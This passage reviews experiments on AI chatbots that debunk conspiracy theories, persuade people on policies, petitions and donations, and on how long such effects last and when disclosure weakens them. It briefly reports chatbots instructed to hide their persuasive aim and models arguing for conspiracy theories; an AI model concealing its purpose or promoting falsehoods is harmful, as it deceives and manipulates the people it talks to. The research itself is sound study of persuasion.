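Comparing the original groups a month later is the safest analysis, but it can easily miss a small effect, because it includes many people whom the AI never persuaded. The researchers therefore also planned a regression that uses how far each person moved:

later belief = *a* + *b* × (belief before the conversation) + *c* × (belief right after it)

Suppose two people both rate their theory about Kirk at 70 before the conversation. Afterwards one still says 70 and the other says 50. If *c* is 0.12, the regression predicts that the second person's later belief about the church attack will be 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 points lower than the first person's, meaning 12% of the change has carried over.

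The study estimated *c* at 12% for the church attack and 19% for the broader conspiracy beliefs, both statistically significant. This share was similar whether or not the AI had argued with people, but the dialogue produced far more change for it to apply to. The researchers estimate that the dialogue lowered later belief by this route by about 0.8 points for the church attack and 1.2 points for the broader beliefs.

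The researchers call these results only suggestive, because random assignment determined who talked to Gemini about Kirk but not who changed their mind. Anything that lowers both the second rating and the later one, without affecting the first, will look like carry-over. They think such influences are unlikely, since the first two ratings were only minutes apart.

Noise in the ratings is harder to dismiss. Suppose two people each give a rating of 70 and then chat about cats and dogs. One usually answers about 70, while the other usually answers about 50 and happened to answer high. When asked again, they say 70 and 50. A month later, the second person is also less suspicious about the church attack, because they were less suspicious all along. The regression would count this as a change that carried over, although neither person changed their mind. This could also explain why the share was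 similar in groups where nobody had argued about Kirk. The group comparisons deserve more weight, and they showed no effect for the church attack.

### Attitudes toward Jews

Correcting false beliefs about a group of people might reduce hostility to that group. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in January 2025 in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Rand (2025) announced the results as a working paper that November in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*.

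About half of the 2,432 Americans in the initial survey (1,224 people) rated at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories above 50. The most popular theory was that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. These respondents explained the theory they believed most and their evidence for it. Their reasons varied widely. Among those who thought Jewish groups were deliberately changing the makeup of the American population, 60% of the supporting claims came from only one person each, so a standard rebuttal would have missed most of them.

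One group then talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against the theory. A second group discussed working from home with Claude. A third did the same, then read a message stating that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. The message told participants what the researchers were looking for without giving them any evidence, so it helps check whether they were just trying to please the researchers.

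The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and by 9.3 points more than the warning message. At most about 4 points of the drop therefore came from the warning, and most of it came from the evidence. The effect was about as large as for theories with no link to prejudice, though it was smaller among people who believed the most antisemitic theories or disliked Jews the most.

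Attitudes changed much less. Participants rated how favourably they viewed Jews from 0 to 100, and the dialogue raised this rating by only 0.95 points relative to the unrelated chat (interval −0.59 to 2.49). But among the 266 people who began below 50, the difference was 7.3 points (interval 3.5 to 11.2). Regression to the mean can't explain this difference, because it would affect the control group too.

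These two results are consistent. The 266 made up about 22% of the sample, so a 7.3-point gain among them and no change in anyone else would raise the overall average by about 1.6 points, which is within the interval. Most people who endorsed an antisemitic theory did not report disliking Jews, and a rating that is already favourable has less room to improve. Still, the claim in the title of Rand's announcement, that the dialogues reduce antisemitism as well as conspiracy beliefs, is true only of the 266.

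Rabb and colleagues infer that conspiracy beliefs help cause prejudice, since correcting the beliefs reduced it. That is plausible, but the dialogue may have affected attitudes in other ways. An AI that explains where the myth of Jewish bankers came from is also likely to describe centuries of persecution, which could make a reader more sympathetic whether or not they give up the theory.

About five weeks later, 896 participants answered the questions again. A regression like the one in the Kirk study estimated that 49% of the change in belief remained, along with 53% of the change in attitudes among people whose attitudes were unfavourable at the start. A simple comparison of the groups also found a lasting effect on belief, but no significant effect on attitudes. The evidence that the improvement in attitudes lasts therefore comes only from the regression, which noise can distort, especially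 in a subgroup chosen for its low first ratings.

### What people say they will do

In their second experiment in 2024, Costello and colleagues asked people how they would treat others who shared their theory. Those who had debated it with the AI were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted it (standardised effect 0.39), and to ignore or argue with believers they met (0.42). They were not clearly less willing to protest in support of the theory, but few had wanted to in the first place. In the Kirk study, too, the dialogue had no effect on support for political violence, which was already very low.

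The 2026 experiments on promoting conspiracies came closer to measuring behaviour. In one, 1,272 people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after talking to an AI, and rated how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would probably post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, these changes were much smaller, although most of the models tested shifted private belief by about as much in either direction.

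The gap also appeared among people whose belief had not moved in the AI's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing things that might be false, because doing so can damage their reputation. If so, an assistant could slow the spread of a rumour by making people doubt it slightly, even if they still half believe it. But nobody published these posts, for ethical reasons, and a public post to friends who share the theory might be harder to write.

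Researchers can also study the link between belief and action through errors about practical matters. For example, people who worry about climate change tend to overrate actions that save little carbon and underrate those that save a lot. In *Addressing climate action misperceptions with generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,201 Americans who were already alarmed about the climate, unlike the sceptics in most AI studies of the subject. One group questioned a version of GPT-4.1 that had data on the carbon savings of different actions and instructions to suggest only feasible ones, so it would not recommend a heat pump to a renter. The others used ordinary GPT-4.1, searched the web without AI summaries, or did nothing.

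Everyone then ranked 14 actions by how much carbon they save, and said how likely they were to take each one.

| Group | Average ranking error (places) | Intention to take high-impact actions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised chatbot | 4.01 | 3.56 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.23 | 3.43 |
| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 |
| Nothing | 4.26 | 3.40 |

The specialised chatbot improved rankings compared with the ordinary one and with doing nothing, but not reliably compared with a web search, and the improvement was tiny. Someone ranking the 14 actions at random would be off by about 4.6 places on average, and even the best group did only a little better. When people instead rated each action's effect as small, moderate or large, the groups did not differ.

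On intentions, the specialised chatbot clearly beat only the web search. Its advantage over doing nothing just missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The ordinary chatbot's average was almost the same as that of people who did nothing. The researchers conclude that ordinary chatbots motivate people too, because the two chatbots did not differ significantly, but that doesn't show they are equally effective.

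People who used the specialised chatbot became better at ranking which actions matter most, but this apparently did not explain why they planned to do more. The chatbot may have helped more by suggesting things they could do. Support for climate policies did not change, and was already about 85 out of 100 in every group.

Remshard and colleagues did not measure participants' later behaviour, since installing a heat pump or giving up meat can't be observed in a short study. They point out that people often fail to carry out their intentions to help the climate. A difference of 0.16 points on a five-point scale may therefore not change what people do.

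### What people do

The best evidence about actual behaviour comes from experiments that tried to persuade people to act rather than to correct an error. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. Compared with a conversation about a neutral topic, one about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

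A few minutes with an AI can change behaviour, but the conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, telling the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the AI combine all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points.

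A correlation near zero doesn't prove that attitudes have no influence on behaviour, because it compares a small number of averages, each with some error, and the effects on signing were all fairly similar. The differences in who responded are more informative. Attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Informing people and getting them to act may therefore work on different groups.

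This is a problem for debiasing, because the dialogues rely on evidence to correct false beliefs. An assistant that corrects a myth about vaccines may leave the person better informed but no more likely to make an appointment. It might do better to add a practical step, such as asking when and where they could go. Making a specific plan was one of the more effective strategies for the petitions, raising signing by 21.2 points.

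AI can also persuade people to give up money. Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 explain to participants what a charitable donation would achieve. This raised donations by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, 14.7 percentage points more than professional canvassers did. But signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus takes only a moment, and participants made the choice right after the conversation. Getting vaccinated or changing one's diet takes more effort and happens later, without the AI there to encourage it.

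## How long the change lasts

Vaccination appointments and elections often come weeks after a conversation with an AI, so a change of mind has to last until then to affect what people do. In Costello and colleagues' dialogues about conspiracy theories, the effect had barely shrunk after two months. In most follow-ups on other subjects, half or more of the effect has disappeared within weeks.

### Two projects on climate scepticism

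In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues asked people to describe their main reservation about climate change. The 1,947 people who had one gave very different answers. The most common, that climate change has natural causes, came from only 15%. Another 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem, and 8% worried about the economic effects of climate policies.

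The researchers randomly assigned these people to three groups. The first talked to an LLM meant to address their reservation, and the second discussed an unrelated topic with it. The third also had the unrelated conversation, then read the standard message for sceptics, which describes the scientific consensus on climate change.

The dialogue made people significantly less sure of their reservation, while the consensus message had no significant effect on it. Both improved general attitudes to climate action, but the dialogue improved them more, especially willingness to make sacrifices. Republicans responded too, though less than Democrats and independents. A month later, about 35% to 40% of the dialogue's effect remained.

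Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland got a more discouraging result in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism*, published in Nature Climate Change. They tested whether conversations with ChatGPT reduced scepticism about climate change in general, against a comparison group that read a press release about a climate science report. Scepticism fell after the conversations, but Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* describes the effects as small and inconsistent. Remshard and colleagues, who compare the two projects, report that the effect had disappeared after two weeks.

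One effect was undetectable after two weeks, while about a third of the other remained after a month. These results may differ less than they seem to, because a small effect that has shrunk can be very hard to tell from no effect. The number of people needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. If 36% of an effect remains, researchers need nearly eight times as many people (1/0.36²) to detect it as reliably as they detected the original. They usually have fewer at follow-up, because some people don't come back.

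How long the effect seems to last also depends on the comparison group. In a made-up example, a chat lowers scepticism by 6 points and a press release lowers it by 4, and both effects later shrink to 2 points. The chat has kept a third of its effect, but its advantage over the press release has fallen from 2 points to zero.

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found a similar pattern with common misconceptions. People discussed a misconception with an AI, read a textbook, or had a neutral conversation with an AI. They rated their most strongly held misconception immediately afterwards, after 10 days and after two months. The dialogue and textbook groups moved somewhat closer together over time, but the neutral group believed the misconception most at every follow-up. A dialogue can therefore still have some benefit even if its advantage over reading shrinks.

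### Vaccines and wind farms

Two other projects found effects that faded on some measures. In *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, 743 vaccine sceptics either had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT or read a fact sheet that rebutted myths. ChatGPT reduced their confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and their intention to refuse a COVID vaccine by 4.3%, while the fact sheet reduced each by less than 1.9%. The effect on refusal was smaller a month later. Neither intervention had much effect on broader scepticism about vaccines, even at first.

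*Evaluating generative AI's potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms* (Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 2,405 people who held beliefs against wind farms. Three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT reduced agreement with misinformation and increased support for wind-farm policies. Some of these effects faded, and ChatGPT did not always do better than static information.

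### Political persuasion as a benchmark

The large experiments on political persuasion show how long AI-induced changes last when the AI is not correcting an error. A month after their 2025 experiments on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. The immediate effect was roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, so about 4 points were left. They call this change durable, but Costello and colleagues used the same word for an effect that had barely shrunk, so the word alone doesn't indicate how much of an effect remained.

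Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had an AI argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. The conversations, about eight minutes long, moved the two groups' candidate preferences apart by about 3 points out of 100. An estimated 34% of the change remained more than a month later (interval 23% to 44%). About 16% of participants did not return for the follow-up, and assuming they had gone back to their original preference lowered the estimate to 25%.

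These estimates come from the kind of regression described in the previous section. Lin and colleagues defend it with simulations of 400 scenarios. The regression detected a lasting effect in 85% of them, while a simple comparison of the groups detected one in only 41%. But the simulations add random error only to the final rating, so they don't address the problem of noise in the earlier ratings.

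The simple comparison put the share retained at 26%, which was not significantly different from zero. The results for voting intentions show how unstable such percentages are when the original effect is small:

| Change in voting intention | Right after | Over a month later | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would vote for Harris, after the pro-Harris AI | 3.06 points | 2.97 points | 97% |
| Would vote for Trump, after the pro-Trump AI | 2.22 points | 0.04 points | 2% |

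Each effect is measured against the AI that argued for the other candidate, so it is hard to believe that one lasted almost fully and the other vanished. The regression puts persistence at 50% for Harris and 63% for Trump, which reverses the order.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again about the political issues they had discussed 5 to 10 months earlier, and 2,782 answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). In the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

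About 14% of the AI's effect therefore remained, compared with about 5% of the humans' effect. The human figure is very uncertain, since its interval runs from a slight reversal to about a quarter of the original effect. But people's opinions clearly drift back after talking to a human too.

### The results side by side

An asterisk marks a regression estimate. The two prebunking figures come from the election experiments described earlier.

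| Intervention | Delay | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Prebunking article on election rumours (Linegar and colleagues, 2024) | 7 to 19 days | 30% |
| Prebunking chatbot or article (Linegar and colleagues, 2026) | About 1 to 3 weeks | 63% |
| ChatGPT on climate scepticism (Hornsey and colleagues) | 2 weeks | None |
| LLM on climate reservations (Czarnek and colleagues) | 1 month | 35% to 40% |
| GPT-4o on political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
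| Claude on antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb and colleagues) | About 5 weeks | 49%* |
| AI on presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues) | Over a month | 34%*, or 26% from a simple comparison |
| GPT-4 Turbo on conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues, 2024) | 2 months | Close to 100% |
| Several AI models on political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders on the same issues | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

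The political results suggest that the effect fades quickly at first, then leaves a small remainder that lasts. If an effect kept losing 60% of what was left every month, almost none of it would remain after ten months, but 14% remained at the ten-month follow-up. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments.

### Why the conspiracy result stands out

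Conversation length doesn't explain the difference in how long the change lasted, because the conspiracy dialogues were slightly shorter on average than the GPT-4o conversations about politics, which took 9 minutes. Personal tailoring doesn't explain it either, because Czarnek's team also had the AI respond to each person's own reservation.

Dropout doesn't seem to explain why the effect lasted, either. If everyone missing from the first conspiracy follow-up had returned to their original belief, about 78% of the effect would have remained. Under the same assumption, 25% of the effect would have remained in the study by Lin and colleagues.

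The models differed, and no study has compared how long different models' effects on the same belief last. But GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o came from the same company and are fairly similar, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The kind of belief is a more plausible explanation. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and someone who learns why the flag on the moon seemed to wave may never find that detail convincing again. An opinion about a tax or a candidate depends on many considerations, and the news keeps adding more. Some of the climate reservations were also not factual errors, such as feeling overwhelmed by climate change. An AI can encourage someone who feels this way, but the feeling may well come back.

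However, the antisemitic theories in the study by Rabb and colleagues were also conspiracy theories, and only about half of that effect remained after five weeks. Prejudice may have led some people back toward them, and the 2024 result may also have been unusually good. To find out, researchers could have the same model discuss a conspiracy theory with some people and a climate claim with others, then follow both groups on the same schedule. Until someone does this, it is safer to expect the effect on a new topic to shrink by about a third after a month than to expect no loss.

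### Why effects fade

The change may fade because people forget the arguments. If so, those who remember the conversation should keep more of the change, and a reminder should bring some of it back. Lin and colleagues asked people what they remembered and used GPT-4o to classify them as recalling something or nothing. Those who recalled something kept an estimated 17 percentage points more of their change in candidate preference, but the interval runs from 5 points less to 40 points more, which is too wide to support or reject the forgetting explanation. Forgetting an argument also doesn't necessarily undo its effect, since a person can remember that a theory turned out to be wrong without remembering why.

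Another possibility is that people keep meeting the false claim. *How a climate science believer could become a skeptic* (Gersema, 2024) describes a study in which even the strongest believers in climate science found sceptical claims more convincing the second time they saw them. According to ANU's *‘Fuel to the fire’*, the study included few climate sceptics, and nobody in it had just talked to an AI. The study shows that repetition could undo a correction, but not that it did so in the AI experiments.

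If effects fade because people are exposed to the claim again, they should fade faster among people who see it more. The closest test is in the election study, where participants reported how much attention they had paid to news about the candidates. People who scored 50 points higher on the 100-point attention scale kept an estimated 15 percentage points less of their change in preference, which fits the explanation but was not statistically significant. But among Harris supporters, the effect on likelihood of voting lasted slightly longer in those who followed the news more. Attention to news is also a poor measure of exposure to the claim, because the news includes arguments for the side the AI took.

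Friends and family could have a similar influence. Someone who gives up a theory that everyone around them believes has to keep disagreeing with them or drop the subject. If so, the effect should fade fastest among people whose friends share the belief. Costello and colleagues found a smaller immediate effect among such people, but that doesn't show that it also fades faster. Friends both repeat the claim and disapprove of anyone who rejects it. To separate these two influences, researchers would also have to ask people whether they feel able to say what they now think. None of these follow-ups separates them.

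The fourth explanation, which Remshard and colleagues also worry about, is that part of the change was only politeness toward the researchers. In the election experiment, people knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). If people lower their rating to be polite, the effect should drop quickly after the conversation ends and then stay level.

Politeness is unlikely to explain an effect that is still there 5 to 10 months later, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue about their own results. But only 1.9 points of their effect remained, and politeness could still explain some of the 11 points that disappeared.

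A simple calculation gives a sense of how much. Let *p* be the share of the immediate effect that is politeness and has gone by the follow-up, and let *r* be the share of the real change that lasts. Then:

share retained = (1 − *p*) × *r*

The experiments in *Just the Facts* suggested that politeness could make up at most about a third of the effect on conspiracy beliefs. In the climate study by Czarnek and colleagues, about 36% of the effect lasted. If politeness made up a third of the initial effect there too, and none of that third lasted, then 54% of the real change (0.36/0.67) would have lasted and nearly half would still have faded.

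Hackenburg and colleagues also considered whether AI persuasion might fade unusually fast because long, rapid replies leave people little time to think of objections. They found no sign of this, since the share of the persuasive effect that remained was at least as large for the AI as for humans. But the human share is so uncertain that a moderate difference in either direction is still possible.

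No study here clearly distinguishes between the four explanations. A fast early drop is consistent with both forgetting and politeness, and people who follow the news differ from others in many ways besides what they see. A better experiment would randomly assign people, a week after the conversation, to read a summary of the AI's arguments, the false claim again, or neither. A separate survey that did not mention the AI could then measure belief in the claim. If the summary restored the effect, forgetting would be the likely cause. If belief rose only among those who had seen the claim again, the likely cause would be repeated exposure.

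### Repeated conversations

Reminders have kept the effects of a prebunking game detectable for months, so a second conversation might also make a change in belief last longer. An assistant that people use every week could easily provide one. But none of the trials in the table randomly assigned people to a second conversation about the same belief. Many participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments had several conversations, but each one within an experiment was about a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues say repeated conversations still need testing.

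The closest study to such a trial is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), which held sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session, people judged news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, and then judged new items without it. Their discernment showed no lasting improvement. The final analysis included only 67 of the original 105 participants, because 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 more for failing attention checks. The study also tested a general skill, so it can't show whether discussing the same false belief again would keep that belief from regaining strength.

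Even if boosters work, they may not add much. Suppose a monthly conversation always lowers belief by 10 points, and 36% of the total effect survives until the next one. Belief would be 3.6 points below its starting level just before the second conversation. With more conversations, the reduction just before each one would level off at 3.6/(1 − 0.36), or about 5.6 points. It could be larger if fading slows over time, as the political results suggest, or smaller if people get less from arguments they have already heard or grow tired of being corrected.

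*Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science* (Bago, Muller and Bonnefon, 2025) suggests an intervention that is easier to repeat. AI reworded headlines about climate science so that sceptics expected to disagree with them less, and this increased their engagement. Because people see headlines every day, this could repeatedly expose sceptics to accurate information without another argument. Increased engagement does not show that their beliefs would change or stay changed.

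## Resistance when the challenger is a machine

An assistant that keeps challenging a user's false belief may annoy them, and people who feel pressured sometimes resist. A machine might provoke less resistance than a person would, because admitting a mistake to it is less embarrassing. But it might provoke more if people resent a computer telling them what to think.

### Reactance theory

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. He assumed that people value being free to choose what they do and think. When someone threatens that freedom, for instance by telling them which opinion to hold, they want to get it back. They can do this by choosing what the other person wants them to avoid, by thinking of objections, or by thinking less of whoever made the threat. The reaction should be stronger when the choice matters more to them.

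Researchers can't observe this motivation directly, so they usually ask people about felt threat to freedom, anger and counterarguing, on scales from 1 to 7. For example, in *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked people whether a chatbot's message had threatened their freedom to choose or tried to pressure them, and whether it had left them irritated, angry, annoyed or aggravated. To measure counterarguing, researchers ask whether people looked for flaws in the arguments or disputed them in their heads.

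Counterarguing alone is weak evidence of reactance, because someone who is calmly checking an argument also looks for flaws in it. Anger and a feeling of pressure are clearer signs. Participants also tend to answer questions about these reactions after giving their final belief rating, so it is hard to know whether arguing back kept them from changing their minds or whether those who were unconvinced remembered arguing more.

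Reactance can weaken a correction without reversing it, which distinguishes it from a backfire effect. In the live chatbot experiments below that measured belief or attitude change, participants moved toward the AI's position on average, even in the conditions that provoked the most resistance.

### An AI or a human expert

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people resist a correction less when they think it comes from a machine. They used GPT-4o to argue with 955 people, of whom 506 had named a conspiracy theory and 449 some other belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Some participants read that they were talking to an AI, and the rest that they were talking to an "expert", which suggests a person. The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

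Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Every group had a debunking conversation, so regression to the mean may account for part of those falls, but it should affect both labels equally.

Not everyone believed the expert label. In comments afterwards, 45% of the group given that label clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. This could have diluted a real effect, although Boissin and colleagues still found no difference when they excluded the people who had detected the AI. They also report that the data favoured a model without label or style effects by a factor of about 518,000. The two models they compared differ by six terms, so this factor doesn't measure the evidence against a label effect alone.

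Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result from 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Participants debated a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4.0. One group knew they were talking to an AI, while another thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

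Belief fell by 7.1 points under the AI label and by about 12.9 points under the human label, and rose slightly in a control group. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, because people might feel less judged by a machine. People also found the AI less neutral and more threatening to their freedom, although the difference in counterarguing was not statistically clear.

Part of the human label's advantage may come from who was excluded from the analysis. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in that group, but had no such reason to exclude anyone from the AI-label group. If the 87 had changed their minds as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI, the average fall under the human label would be about 11 points, and the label's advantage would shrink from 5.9 points to 4. If they had not changed their minds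 at all, the advantage would be 1.7 points.

The wording of the replies could matter too. A second copy of Claude rewrote the replies in both groups to sound more human, which made them less polite, and people may find this stranger from an AI. Ballot and colleagues think it more likely that health is a sensitive topic and that attitudes to AI have soured since the earlier experiment. Both explanations are plausible, but one study on one topic can't separate them. Boissin told PsyPost that her result means only that the source was not a limiting factor in that setting, not that it never matters (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*).

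Resistance also depends on which human the AI replaces. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, showed participants fixed messages that opposed their views on subjects such as universal healthcare and gun control. Participants were more receptive when they thought an AI had written the message than when they thought a social media influencer or an advocacy group had. They also considered ChatGPT less biased and less intent on persuading them than a healthcare expert. The AI's apparent neutrality could be an advantage over an influencer or an advocacy group, which has an obvious stake in the argument, but a disadvantage compared with a student making conversation, who may not have one.

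However, not everyone sees the AI as neutral. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) found that people judged news attributed to AI as negatively as news from outlets on the opposing political side, and were about as reluctant to read it. They strongly preferred outlets that shared their views.

People's guesses about whether their partner is an AI are less informative than randomly assigned labels. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people who thought they had debated an AI had 37% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's position than people who thought they had debated a human. But losing the argument may have influenced the guess, since people might find it less embarrassing to lose to a machine.

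### Revealing the AI's aim

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice, and one that disclosed much more, in the week before the rule took effect.

They asked 1,500 British adults for their views on one of 60 policies, chosen because AI had been fairly persuasive on them in earlier research. A chatbot running on GPT-5.6-terra then argued for the policy with facts and evidence. Everyone read that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone, but people saw different notices:

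- One group saw no notice.
- Another saw a card stating that their partner was an AI, followed by a banner throughout the chat.
- The rest saw the same card with the chatbot's aim, the position it would argue for and the method it would use. The card also quoted some of its actual instructions, including an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. The banner repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

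Support for the policy rose by an average of 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, 13.1 points among those who saw the AI label, and only 6.3 points among those who saw the chatbot's aim and instructions. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain these rises, because the researchers did not select people for opposing the policy.

The AI label gave people almost no new information, since about 98% to 99% of each group knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Of the people who had seen no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. This result suggests that a label has little effect when people can already tell they are talking to an AI, so it doesn't contradict the experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, where people given the other label believed they were talking to a human.

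The fuller notice made people more critical than the AI label alone did. They rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on the 7-point scale, counterargued 0.49 points more and felt about 5 points colder toward the chatbot on a 100-point scale. Anger did not clearly rise, and its average stayed below 2 out of 7 in every group.

The smaller shift looks more like careful scrutiny than full reactance. Someone who learns that a speaker was told to argue one side should expect the best evidence for the other side to be missing, and can reasonably give the arguments less weight. The smaller shift is a loss only if the chatbot's position was right, which is hard to establish for most of the policies in the experiment.

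People who saw the campaign's instructions also considered its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A charity or health agency that runs a persuasive chatbot could therefore damage its reputation, even if the chatbot changes people's minds.

### Suspected partisanship

People may accept that an AI is trying to persuade them and still think it is honest, but they find it harder to ignore a suspicion that it works for their political opponents. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* with 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to persuade them of the view held by most academic economists.

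Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read that AI models can be biased, with no mention of a party. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources on the other party's side. The last group read the third group's warning plus details about the possible political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him beside a leading politician from the other party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

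Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0 to 4 scale when people saw no warning. It fell by 0.93 with the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 with the longer one, so the longer warning reduced the change by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had strongly held the misconception, the share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%.

The warning may have reduced the effect by somewhat more than 28%. Participants had to agree at least moderately with the misconception to take part, and no control group had an unrelated conversation, so some of the 1.20-point fall may be regression to the mean. If 0.20 points of the fall would have happened anyway, the warning removed 0.34 of a 1.00-point effect, or 34%.

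The warnings did not lead people to give up on the conversation. People given the longer warning wrote more and argued more, according to a language model that compared pairs of transcripts. They were not clearly more dismissive, but they reported less trust in AI and less willingness to have it challenge their opinions again.

More Republicans than Democrats already thought ChatGPT was biased against them, but the warnings increased this suspicion in both parties. The loss of persuasion did not differ reliably between the parties or between strong and weak partisans. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that leading politicians already accuse AI companies of bias. Even if a developer makes an assistant more even-handed, it could become less able to correct users' errors if they believe such an accusation.

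People aren't always less receptive to a political opponent, though. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States, found that people became about equally open to other views whether a counterargument came from their own party or the other one. But openness is easier to express than a change of mind, and a declared opponent is different from a supposedly neutral assistant that has just been exposed as partisan.

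### Why disclosure had such different effects

Telling people about the AI's aim halved its effect on their policy views. In *Just the Facts*, a similar announcement barely reduced the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

| | Conspiracy dialogue | Policy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A theory the participant had named | A policy the researchers assigned |
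| Notice | One added sentence about the aim | The aim, method and quoted instructions, with a banner |
| Stated source | A study of people and AI | A campaign promoting the policy |
| People who saw the aim | 132 | 497 |
| Change without disclosure | 10.9 points | 12.6 points |
| Change with disclosure | 9.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Estimated share of the effect lost | 16% (from a gain of 23% to a loss of 56%) | 54% (35% to 73%) |

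The last row shows the published estimates, which adjust for starting views, divided by the change without disclosure. The results are rough because the calculation treats that change as exact.

The ranges overlap between 35% and 56%, so both experiments are compatible with a loss of that size. The experiment by Costello and colleagues was only just large enough to reliably detect a loss of about 6.8 points, like the policy chatbot's. Combining the two published intervals gives a difference between the losses of about 5 points, with a rough interval from 0 to 10. The losses may really differ, but the difference could be much smaller than the contrast between "no effect" and "half the effect" suggests.

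The notices also gave people different reasons to be suspicious. The conspiracy believers read that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true. The next sentence called the AI "neutral and non-judgmental", which may have reduced some of the suspicion this raised. They would have discovered the AI's aim even without the notice, since its first reply disputed their theory.

The policy notice revealed that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose, which people could not easily have found out by talking to it. Such orders are evidence of bad faith, however good the arguments are. The experiment can't show how much this mattered, because the same card also revealed the aim and the method. But an honest assistant would not need such orders, so the 54% loss may overestimate what it would lose by being open about its purpose.

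People in every group knew about the campaign, so it can't explain the loss by itself, but it could have made the disclosure more damaging. A campaign gains from winning support for its policy, while a researcher has no obvious reason to care whether a participant believes in a faked moon landing. The partisan warnings fit this explanation because they also suggested a motive for the AI to mislead people.

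Finally, knowing that a speaker is one-sided may matter more for opinions about policy than for beliefs about facts. A speaker can make a misleading case about a policy from true statements by leaving out half of the considerations. Factual claims leave less room for this, because good evidence about what happened remains good whoever offers it. The distinction has limits, though, since the policy chatbot also relied on facts, and the partisan warnings weakened corrections of economic misconceptions, many of which are about facts.

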